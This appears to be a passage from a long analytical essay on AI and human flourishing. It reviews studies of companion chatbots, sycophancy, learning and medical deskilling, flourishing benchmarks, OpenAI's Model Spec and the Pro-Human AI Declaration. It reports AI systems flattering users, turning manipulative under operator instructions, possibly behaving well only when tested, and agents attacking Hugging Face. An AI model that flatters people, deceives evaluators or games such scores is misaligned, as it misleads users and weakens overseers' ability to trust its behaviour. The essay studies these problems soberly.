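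Questioning the same people repeatedly helps to establish whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a research summary on an app company's website, describes a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults. Those who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and those who were lonelier tended to use chatbots more. Moen also reports experiments in which a short session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. These findings are compatible, because a chatbot could make a bad evening easier and so remove the reason to ring a friend. But the year-long study can't rule out other causes, such as an illness or a divorce that could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

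The evidence that using AI for errands leaves people with slightly less company is stronger than the evidence that AI companions make people lonely, though critics have mostly worried about companions. No long trial has yet randomly assigned lonely people to have a companion or not, which would be the way to find out whether companions make them lonelier.

### Flattery and apology

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. They gave eleven leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, although the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case.

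The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. On seven-point scales, those who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the experiments with imaginary disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who got the sycophantic AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

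People trusted the flattering system more and were more eager to use it again. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, and the advice swayed both groups about equally.

These experiments measured what people intended after one conversation, and few people make every apology they plan. A more basic weakness is that the experiments compared a flattering AI with a disapproving one, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

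A later set of experiments did include a neutral AI, which presented several points of view without taking sides. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, those who talked to the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were just as able to see the other side. The researchers measured blame and perspective-taking rather than willingness to apologise, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does suggest that part of the earlier effect came from the criticism.

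Their main trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 American participants. Those with an AI system had twelve conversations with it about personal problems. Users of the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. They spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think an AI that makes people feel understood without effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends.

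That explanation is plausible, but the trial supports it only in part. Three of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself) showed no clear effect. Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and most chatbot conversations carry less risk.

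Giving users a choice of styles probably won't solve the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They chose it because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was useful.

### Base rates in real conversations

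We need usage records to measure how often people run into problems in ordinary use, because in trials the experimenters choose what the AI does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors also helped write the theory of gradual disempowerment, but here they studied individuals. They count a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, or that their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values.

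Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning that a conversation could have had one of these effects, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion. They also looked for signs that an effect had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations | About one in |
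|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed with users who believed a conspiracy was stalking them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word, over fifty or a hundred exchanges, and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

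The one-in-2,100 figure is a rate per conversation, so a person's risk grows with use. If every conversation carried the same risk, somebody who had 300 a year would have about a 13% chance of at least one such episode. The risk is surely uneven, close to zero for a programmer and much higher for someone isolated and frightened. The researchers calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

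The true rates could be higher, because people who follow bad advice don't usually come back to report it. They could also be lower, because another AI model did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always chose "mild" would be within one level of three of them. The study also doesn't compare these rates with how often the same things happen without AI. Friends write each other's romantic messages too, and relatives sometimes confirm suspicions they should question.

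Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use approval like this to train their models, so training can reward flattery unless someone corrects for it.

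### Learning with a machine and working without it

Whether AI harms learning seems to depend a good deal on how it responds when a student gets stuck. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. Over four maths sessions, some classes practised with only their books and notes, others had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third set had a tutoring version that was given the solutions and usual mistakes and offered hints instead of answers. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

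During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their notes, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised with only their notes, and pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the notes-only group. Many pupils had evidently been copying answers. They didn't realise they had learned less, which is a reason not to rely on students' own opinions of a learning tool.

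The trial was well designed, but it covered only one school and a few lessons. It used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that got many of the problems wrong, and pupils sat the exam straight after practice. The results therefore don't show how a pupil would do after a year with a current system. The tutor improved practice results by 127%, but pupils who used it did no better on the exam than those who practised with their notes.

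Unlike pupils, who are still acquiring a skill, doctors already have one and may lose it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors become worse at working without such help once they are used to it.

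In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had done without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall is real, about one in seventeen of the later patients left with a growth that the same doctors would previously have found.

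The apparent loss of skill may not be real, because colonoscopies were not randomly assigned to take place with or without AI. If doctors used AI for the patients who worried them most, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. Seasonal changes could matter too, since the two periods covered different months. Prospective studies are better suited to this question because researchers can plan the comparison in advance, as Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Beginners might even benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better colonoscopies later, but they compared only six doctors.

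There is also some evidence of lasting benefit outside medicine. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, agents who had worked with the AI assistant kept some of their extra speed when it went offline, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. People may learn less from a system that points to a spot on a screen than from one that shows how a good agent would answer an angry customer.

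Even if the Polish result is right, patients could still be better off with AI. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review from 2026, reports that randomised trials have consistently found higher detection with AI while it is on, though mostly of very small growths. Suppose that a hospital's doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives. Afterwards they find them in 34% with AI and in 22% without it. The hospital breaks even when it uses AI for half of its colonoscopies, since

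0.5 × 34 + 0.5 × 22 = 28,

and it comes out ahead if it uses AI for more than half. These figures are invented, apart from the rough size of the Polish fall, but they show why a hospital that has AI for only a few patients has most to fear from deskilling. Detection is also an imperfect measure of benefit. The review notes a 39% increase in the removal of a kind of polyp that seldom matters, and nobody has yet shown that the extra detection prevents deaths.

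The best evidence that AI can help doctors comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. For half of them, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual. For the other half, AI software estimated the risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones.

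Breast cancer screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had cut the radiologists' reading by 44%.

A critic who says that AI makes medicine worse has to account for this trial, which is far larger and better controlled than the Polish study. The two don't conflict, because the Swedish researchers measured how well radiologists and software do together, while the Polish researchers measured how well doctors do when the software is off. AI could improve screening and still leave the people who do it less able to work alone. A radiologist who reads 44% fewer scans also gets less practice, and the trial wasn't designed to measure the effect of that over ten years.

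I don't think a humanist should give up detecting seven cancers in a hundred to preserve radiologists' skills, and Tasioulas, who accepts that most patients will want the more accurate diagnosis, presumably wouldn't either. A hospital can keep much of the accuracy and much of the skill. It could have each doctor do some sessions every month without AI, on scans that somebody else will check, and record what they miss. This would take some time, but the hospital would also learn whether deskilling was happening.

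### Design, amount of use and open questions

The harms with the best experimental support depend on design. In the Turkish school, much the same model damaged learning only when it gave students the answers. Ibrahim and colleagues used a single model for their flattering and neutral systems, changing only its instructions and how they processed its replies. Researchers can even vary one trait by degrees. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, over twenty daily sessions.

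This helps humanist critics who want to influence policy, because a company can change a design and an inspector can test it. For example, a regulator could run disputes like those from the Reddit forum through every new model and publish how often it sides with the person in the wrong. Such work complements safety research, since flattery is a small failure of alignment, in which the system has learned to win approval when its makers wanted it to help. A method that reduced flattery in marriage advice might also help to stop a more capable system from telling its overseers what they want to hear.

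The evidence on the amount of use is weaker. Fang and colleagues found that heavy users fared worse, but those people chose to use AI heavily, so their use may not have been the cause. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness about as much for light daily users as for heavy ones. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, perhaps because it had become part of more of their routines or because early adopters differ from other users. A daily time limit would therefore be a poor first remedy for adults. It would treat an hour of debugging the same as an hour of confiding in a companion, although evidence from Claude's users suggests that the risks are very different.

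Several of the critics' larger claims remain unproven. Nobody has shown that AI companions cause lasting loneliness, or that doctors who use AI lose skills that a few weeks of practice would not restore. We also don't know whether people who intend not to apologise after talking to a flattering chatbot end up with fewer friends. The average effects found so far on loneliness and social life are small, which is a fair objection to calling them a crisis, although a small average can hide serious harm to a few people.

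### A few weeks and a few decades

A critic who worries about the culture could accept all of these results and still worry, because a trial compares individuals who live in the same society. A participant who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks could ring a mother who knew the recipe and was pleased to hear from her. If everybody had been asking machines for twenty years, the mother might not know the recipe, and the call might seem strange to both of them. One person's fortnight without AI is therefore weak evidence of what a society without it would be like. The true effect could be much larger than 0.10 standard deviations, or smaller if people found other reasons to ring.

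Studies of deskilling have a similar limitation. The Polish doctors had learned to do colonoscopies without AI, so there was an earlier standard to compare them with. A doctor who has always worked with AI has no such record, so a before-and-after study would find no decline even if she could do little alone.

People's standards can also change. The participants in these trials judged their friendships by expectations they had formed before chatbots existed. Somebody who grows up with a companion that never tires or disagrees may expect less from friends, or want fewer of them, and still report being satisfied. Tasioulas objects to relying on preferences because people adapt them to their circumstances, and the same objection applies to satisfaction surveys.

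None of this shows that the long-run effects will be bad. We can't extrapolate a two-week effect to a lifetime, because people adjust. Schools can go back to exams on paper, and friends may come to think it rude to send machine-written messages. The systems will change too. Ibrahim and colleagues wiped their chatbot's memory after each conversation, but many assistants now remember what users tell them, which could make them better advisers or more seductive ones.

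Researchers could learn more about long-term effects by testing pupils, doctors and other groups on the same skills every few years, without AI, and by comparing schools or towns that adopt a system at different times. They would need to start soon because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, people who don't use AI are becoming scarce. This is one reason the team had to pay users to stop using it.

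## Attempts to measure flourishing and design AI for it

Trials with users take months, and the company has often replaced the model by the time researchers publish the results. Several groups have therefore tried to make flourishing something developers can design for and inspectors can check before release.

### Positive alignment

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026) makes the broadest design proposal, which is to build AI systems that actively support flourishing while remaining safe. Researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed in a personal capacity. The paper calls most existing safety work "negative alignment" because it aims to prevent harm, and compares it to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness and so learned less about what makes a life go well. Laukkonen and colleagues want positive alignment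 to complement safety research, and they accept that developers who can't make a system do what people intend are unlikely to make one that helps people flourish.

They argue that a chatbot can obey every prohibition and still be bad for people, for example by writing all of a student's essays. Training on users' approval doesn't solve this, because people often prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. Lists of prohibitions also contain value judgements that few people notice. A model will refuse to help someone build a bomb, but it may help a factory farm run more efficiently, which some people consider a serious wrong. As agents do more kinds of work, nobody can list every harm in advance.

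Laukkonen and colleagues think a system with good aims would cope better in situations that no rule covers, and might never become a flatterer. Safety researchers would have good reason to want this, but the main support so far is another analogy with psychology, where building people's strengths can reduce psychiatric symptoms. Researchers could test the claim directly by training two copies of a model, one mainly on prohibitions and the other also on positive aims, and comparing them in situations not covered in training.

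A positively aligned system would resemble a good doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the decision to them. Suppose a woman tells her assistant in January that she wants to learn Spanish to talk to her mother-in-law, and in March she asks it to translate a letter. An ordinary assistant would translate it, while a positively aligned one would remember her goal and offer to correct a draft she wrote herself. If she said she was in a hurry, it would translate the letter. Its developers would count the exchange as a success if she sent the letter and needed less help with the next one.

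To build such a system, Laukkonen and colleagues would change every stage of training. Developers would remove toxic texts and add ones that show good judgement and draw on many ethical traditions. They would reward honesty and helpfulness separately instead of merging them into one score. They would also give the system a memory that distinguishes a user's long-term projects from passing impulses.

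Most of this has not been tested as a whole. In one partial test, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative group of a thousand people to draft principles for a model. The model trained on them was less biased and did equally well on standard tests. This shows that the public can help write a model's principles, but the researchers did not measure whether its users' lives went better. Laukkonen and colleagues want to find that out through long-term studies of users' autonomy, skill and resilience.

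### Return on Flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a measure for companies and governments that are deciding whether to adopt AI. Ruan and Teubner work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and Bremen at WTW, a consulting and insurance firm. Their measure, Return on Flourishing (RoF), adapts the idea of return on investment. It covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Evaluators would combine survey answers with records such as sickness absence, give each dimension a weight, and add the results to get a flourishing score F. If C is the cost of the intervention, then

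RoF = (F after − F before) ÷ C.

This formula compares people with their earlier selves, which can mislead. Elsewhere in the paper, Ruan and colleagues require evaluators to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the intervention (the counterfactual). Suppose a company spends $1 million on an AI assistant for 2,000 employees, and their average score rises from 6.0 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. The formula gives 2,000 × 0.3 = 600 points per million dollars. But if scores at similar offices without the assistant rose from 6.0 to 6.2 in the same year, perhaps because of a pay rise, the assistant added only 0.1 points per person, or 200 points. If scores at those offices had instead risen to 6.4, the assistant would have done harm, even though its users were better off than a year before.

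Ruan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that introduces AI in stages over twelve months, so that offices still waiting for it serve as the comparison. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the company makes money, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under RoF, the company would have to redesign the system before expanding it, for example by guaranteeing jobs, sharing the gains or giving workers a say in how they use it. The comparison is sensible but imperfect, because employees in the waiting offices would know the software was coming. If that worried them, their lower scores would make the software's effects look better than they were.

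Approval requires more than a positive RoF. No dimension may fall below an agreed minimum, no group may suffer an unacceptable loss, the result must hold under different weights, and no feasible alternative may do better. These rules answer Tasioulas's objection about the Roman arena.

Ruan and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to maximise a weighted sum of flourishing and conventional goals such as profit. This conflicts with their rules, because in a weighted sum enough profit can offset any loss of flourishing. They say that RoF is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward. Nobody has yet tried the method in a real company or worked out what the weights should be.

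### Benchmarks for flourishing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing AI models. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a project led by the technology company Gloo. Rumage (2025) describes HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology. The newest and largest is ImpactBench, introduced in October by *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026).

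| Benchmark | Tests | Judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing AI Benchmark (July 2025) | 1,229 questions on seven dimensions; 28 models | An answer key for over 75% of questions, AI models for the rest | The best model scored 72 out of 100 |
| HumaneBench (November 2025) | 800 scenarios on eight principles; 15 models | Three AI models, plus some human scoring | Ten models turned harmful when told to ignore users' well-being |
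| ImpactBench (October 2026) | 48,540 simulated conversations on 809 behaviours; ten models | An AI model, with experts checking samples | Models showed good behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided harmful ones in 53.1% |

The Flourishing AI Benchmark scores models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Hilliard and colleagues combine the seven scores with a geometric mean (the seventh root of their product) so that a high score on one dimension cannot hide a low score on another. The penalty for a low score is small unless that score is close to zero. The top model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43 on faith and between 66 and 88 on everything else. Its geometric mean was 72, and its ordinary average would have been 73.

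Many of the questions test knowledge. More than a fifth of the total are health questions with an answer key, taken from tests of anatomy, medicine and nutrition. A model can answer these correctly without making anybody healthier. Hilliard and colleagues set 90 as the mark of strong alignment, a threshold they call "somewhat arbitrary". The results are also out of date, because companies have replaced all the leading models on the list.

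HumaneBench is better at showing how easily a model's good conduct breaks down. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) reports that researchers tested each model with its usual settings, with instructions to put well-being first, and with instructions to disregard it. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports that only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stayed prosocial when told to disregard well-being. Companies that build companion apps on somebody else's model write their own instructions, so a model that treats users well by default may manipulate them in the app.

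ImpactBench uses six-turn conversations because some harms appear only gradually. One AI model writes a scenario, and another plays a teenager or adult with a hidden goal that puts pressure on the model under test. A judge model then decides whether a given behaviour occurred. In one conversation, a model began by asking a student for ideas and ended by supplying the thesis, the outline and the complete essay.

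According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, learning was the weakest area. Models showed the desired behaviours in 45.9% of tests and avoided the harmful ones in only 16.3%. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time.

A model passes a test of good behaviour if the behaviour appears in the conversation, and fails a test of harmful behaviour if that behaviour appears. A talkative model that does a little of everything would therefore do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, so the results do not show that models are better at helping than at avoiding harm. The simulated users also press hard for bad behaviour, so these percentages do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

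### Agency and care in OpenAI's rules

Some developers have put similar aims into their own rules. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Two of the values, human agency and care, are close to what humanist critics want. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them, a model supports agency when it leaves people better able to understand things and make their own decisions. A model shows care by considering everyone its work affects, respecting the norms of the setting or profession, and being reliable.

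However, the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and these values can conflict. If a student asks for a finished essay, being faithful to the request seems to mean writing it, while supporting the student's agency means teaching them to write it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show a model what to do in difficult cases. He considers the new Spec much like the old one in philosophy and practice.

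OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. The ten models tested in ImpactBench together showed good behaviours on agency and purpose in 56.0% of tests and avoided harmful ones in 43.9%. Outside researchers could hold OpenAI to the Spec by running the same tests on its next models and checking whether they do better.

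### Putting extinction on the same scale

None of these benchmarks measures the risk of extinction, but a flourishing measure could include it. Suppose that an AI service raises the flourishing of 10,000 people by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, a gain of 2,000 points. Suppose also that building it requires a more capable model, which adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. If 8.2 billion people are living at an average of 7 points, and death counts as zero, the expected loss is

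8,200,000,000 × 7 ÷ 100,000 = 574,000 points.

That is 287 times the gain. The service would be worthwhile only if it added less than about a 1 in 29 million chance of extinction. These figures compare people's lives at one moment. If the service's benefits wore off, counting years would make the loss even larger, because the dead would lose all the years they had left.

The designers would have to include this risk deliberately, because surveys only cover people who are alive. If a disaster killed the unhappiest half of humanity, the average score would go up. A measure has to use totals and count each death as a loss to reflect the deaths. Hilliard and colleagues explicitly leave out job losses and dangers that emerge when AI operates at scale. Ruan and colleagues want evaluators to weigh risks, but their formula divides by the resources invested and has no separate term for a small chance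 of disaster.

Including extinction would bring back the dispute over its probability. A company that put the added risk at 1 in 100 million would calculate an expected loss of only 574 points and approve the service, and no survey of well-being could disprove its estimate. A fixed limit on added risk, like the minimums in RoF, would at least stop companies from using larger benefits to justify more risk, but somebody would still have to estimate that risk.

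Ruan and colleagues also hope that a decline in flourishing would give early warning of a catastrophe. This might work for gradual disempowerment, if the measure included people's real influence as well as their satisfaction. It would not work for a sudden escape. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had no noticeable effect on the public's loneliness or health beforehand.

### Scores that developers can game

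Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. A score for flourishing is especially vulnerable because flourishing is hard to observe directly, so the score relies on signs that are easy to produce without it.

In the Flourishing AI Benchmark, if a model answers a question about retirement savings and mentions talking to family, a judge may also score the answer on relationships. This is meant to reward advice that considers a person's whole life, but a developer could raise the score by training the model to mention family in every answer about money, even to users who have none. The overall score is a geometric mean, so it rises more when a model improves in a weak area than when it gains the same number of points in a strong one. For o3, ten more points on faith would raise the overall score by about 2.2, while ten more on finances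 would raise it by about 1.1. The easiest way to improve the score might therefore be to train the model to talk about God more often.

Companies could game RoF too. Sickness absence falls when employees become healthier, but also when they are afraid to call in sick. An employer could raise its average score by dismissing its unhappiest staff. To prevent this, evaluators would have to keep surveying people after they left, and someone other than the employer would have to choose the measures.

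Hidden tests would help because developers could not train on the exact questions. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend them, along with attempts to trick the model into flattery. But models often recognise tests, and one that behaves well only when tested could pass hidden ones too. Safety researchers have the same problem when they test for deception, so a way to make tests indistinguishable from real use would benefit both programmes.

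### Paternalism and disagreement about the good life

An AI system that promotes flourishing may have to refuse some of its user's requests. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that people have consented to from values that a company imposes on them. A gambler who tells his assistant never to help him bet after midnight has authorised the refusal, but he hasn't consented if the company decides for itself that he gambles too much.

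Consent doesn't settle every case, because the gambler may withdraw it at one in the morning, and the developer then has to decide which of his wishes to follow. Users can also choose systems that are bad for them. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, most participants preferred the flattering chatbot. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may override someone's stated preferences for their long-term good.

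Benchmarks contain judgements about paternalism as well. In one ImpactBench conversation, a model gave a balanced account of a job offer, then advised turning the job down when the user pressed for a definite answer. MIT Media Lab presents this as a failure that emerged over the conversation. Some users would find it more condescending if an adviser withheld its opinion.

Different views of the good life can produce different scores. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Harvard programme, regards religious community as a path to flourishing but not a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a seventh dimension, partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people active in a church tend to flourish more. Without that dimension, which an atheist could reject while accepting the rest of the benchmark, o3 would have scored 78 instead of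 72.

Laukkonen and colleagues would let communities choose their own standards. For example, a parent could buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity and apply it to a general-purpose model. They think some central control is acceptable for safety, but that any central definition of the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. This would limit AI companies' power to choose everybody's values, but it would make success harder to check because regulators would have no common standard to enforce. Children would also have to live with the standards their parents chose.

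One compromise is to enforce only the results that hold under many different weights, which Ruan and colleagues already require before a company expands a system. A chatbot that makes teenagers dependent on it would do badly on almost any account of a good life. Where the result depends on how much faith or creativity matters, evaluators could publish the separate scores and let people choose, as ImpactBench does, without naming a best model. This fits Tasioulas's view that some choices have no single best answer. A regulator could then use the standard to stop clear failures, but not to choose the best system.

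### Models that grade models

All three benchmarks rely on AI judges, because people could not read tens of thousands of conversations every time a company released a model. Hilliard and colleagues cite research in which an AI judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. But one of their own judges, GPT-4o mini, scored only 6% on the character questions that had an answer key. Those multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25%, and the low score may reflect trouble with the format more than poor moral judgement. GPT-4o mini also comes from the same company as the winning model. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges may favour related models and that research on this is mixed.

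Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked their judge more carefully. When outside experts reviewed a sample of its verdicts, their majority view matched the judge's in 83.3% of cases. However, the sample covered only 18 of the 809 behaviours, and the experts often disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the behaviours with the lowest agreement, there is hardly a human standard for the judge to match. Adding more experts would not necessarily help, because they may disagree about where kindness ends and flattery begins.

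Even a perfect judge would assess the model's behaviour, not its effect on a person. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that a model can pass a test of supporting agency without making its users more autonomous, and calls linking scores to real outcomes an essential next step. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning people to a high-scoring or a low-scoring model for several months, then measuring what they can do without it and how their friendships have fared. If the two groups had similar results, a school or a parent would have little reason to choose a model by its score.

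## What declarations and laws show

From July 2027, companies will have to assess how a new companion chatbot might harm children before offering it to them in California, and cite the public benchmarks they consulted. Concern for flourishing will then affect whether a product goes on sale. Few humanist principles have had this kind of legal effect. Legislators, unlike critics drafting a declaration, have to specify what counts as a breach and who may punish it.

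### The Pro-Human declaration

The Future of Life Institute, the safety organisation that published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, hosted a meeting on AI in a New Orleans hotel from 26 to 28 January 2026. About 90 church leaders, trade unionists, conservative academics and progressive organisers attended. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute released on 4 March.

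*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has supporters who seldom sign anything together. The institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Yoshua Bengio also signed. According to its website, the declaration now has the support of 908 people and 313 organisations. The newspaper Dawn reported that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, called the declaration "the first time that there is a very clear alternative presented".

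The declaration groups 33 principles (Dawn counted 34) under five themes: human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of human experience, personal freedom and agency, and the duties of AI companies. Many would be familiar to readers of Leo or Vallor. For example, it says companies must not exploit children's emotional attachment, and AI should not take the place of family, friends or faith communities. Other principles come from safety research, such as the rules that powerful systems must have an off-switch and that nobody may design them to copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve" or resist shutdown.

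The most far-reaching principle would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would need just the first condition. The second is a humanist addition, and it bears on the dispute about handover because building a superintelligence would remain illegal until the public wanted it, even if every scientist agreed that it was safe and kind.

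The principle doesn't define superintelligence or name anyone to decide when there is enough consensus. Mustafa Suleyman could therefore sign the declaration, although in 2025 he set up a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He may be consistent, since he says he wants only systems that people can control. But if someone trying to build superintelligence can accept the ban, its wording leaves the hardest decision open.

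### Convergence or borrowed language

A sceptic could see the declaration as extinction politics presented in humanist language. For a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), and safety groups have only lately turned to the public. By then, message tests had suggested that extinction was their least persuasive topic. The institute's $8 million advertising campaign is called "Protect What's Human", and the declaration does not contain the word "extinction".

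The institute that hosted the meeting also supplied the document's unifying idea. *Keep the Future Human*, an account by Richardson, an official of the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes how the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, opened the meeting. He said that companies had begun a "race to replace", that general intelligence would replace human work, and that superintelligence was a race for power. This puts a teacher worried about her job and a researcher worried about extinction on the same side, but they would want different things if somebody invented a perfectly controllable system that could teach.

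Still, the declaration puts its safety demands first and in plain words, so the other signatories, including any bishops, could hardly have missed the ban on superintelligence. The institute has also done some work on ordinary harms. Five days after the release, it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and create a form for reporting harm from companion apps. Campaigners further from the institute combine ordinary harms with extinction. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition in support, objects to surveillance, addicted children and energy bills, and also asks that AI "not wipe us out".

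The declaration's signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, and the institute alone signed the preamble. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, added its own statement that work is essential to human dignity and that workers must help decide when and how employers use AI. But none of the 33 principles requires an employer to consult anybody. The closest is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work should have "democratic support", which a government could claim after any election.

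The principles don't mention discrimination either, although bias is a central subject of AI ethics research. Omitting it may have been necessary to get Bannon and Nader to agree. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy and works on fairness and accountability, told the Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing AI camps has polarised the field just when the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her complaint is better targeted than the usual one about distraction, because it concerns alliances and money rather than what newspaper readers think about.

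The coalition has therefore converged on human control and on protecting children. Its members talk about work in similar terms but share hardly any demands. If unions started lobbying for the ban on superintelligence, or the institute spent its advertising money on supporting collective bargaining, that would show how deep the agreement goes.

### Ten secular principles and the charge of emptiness

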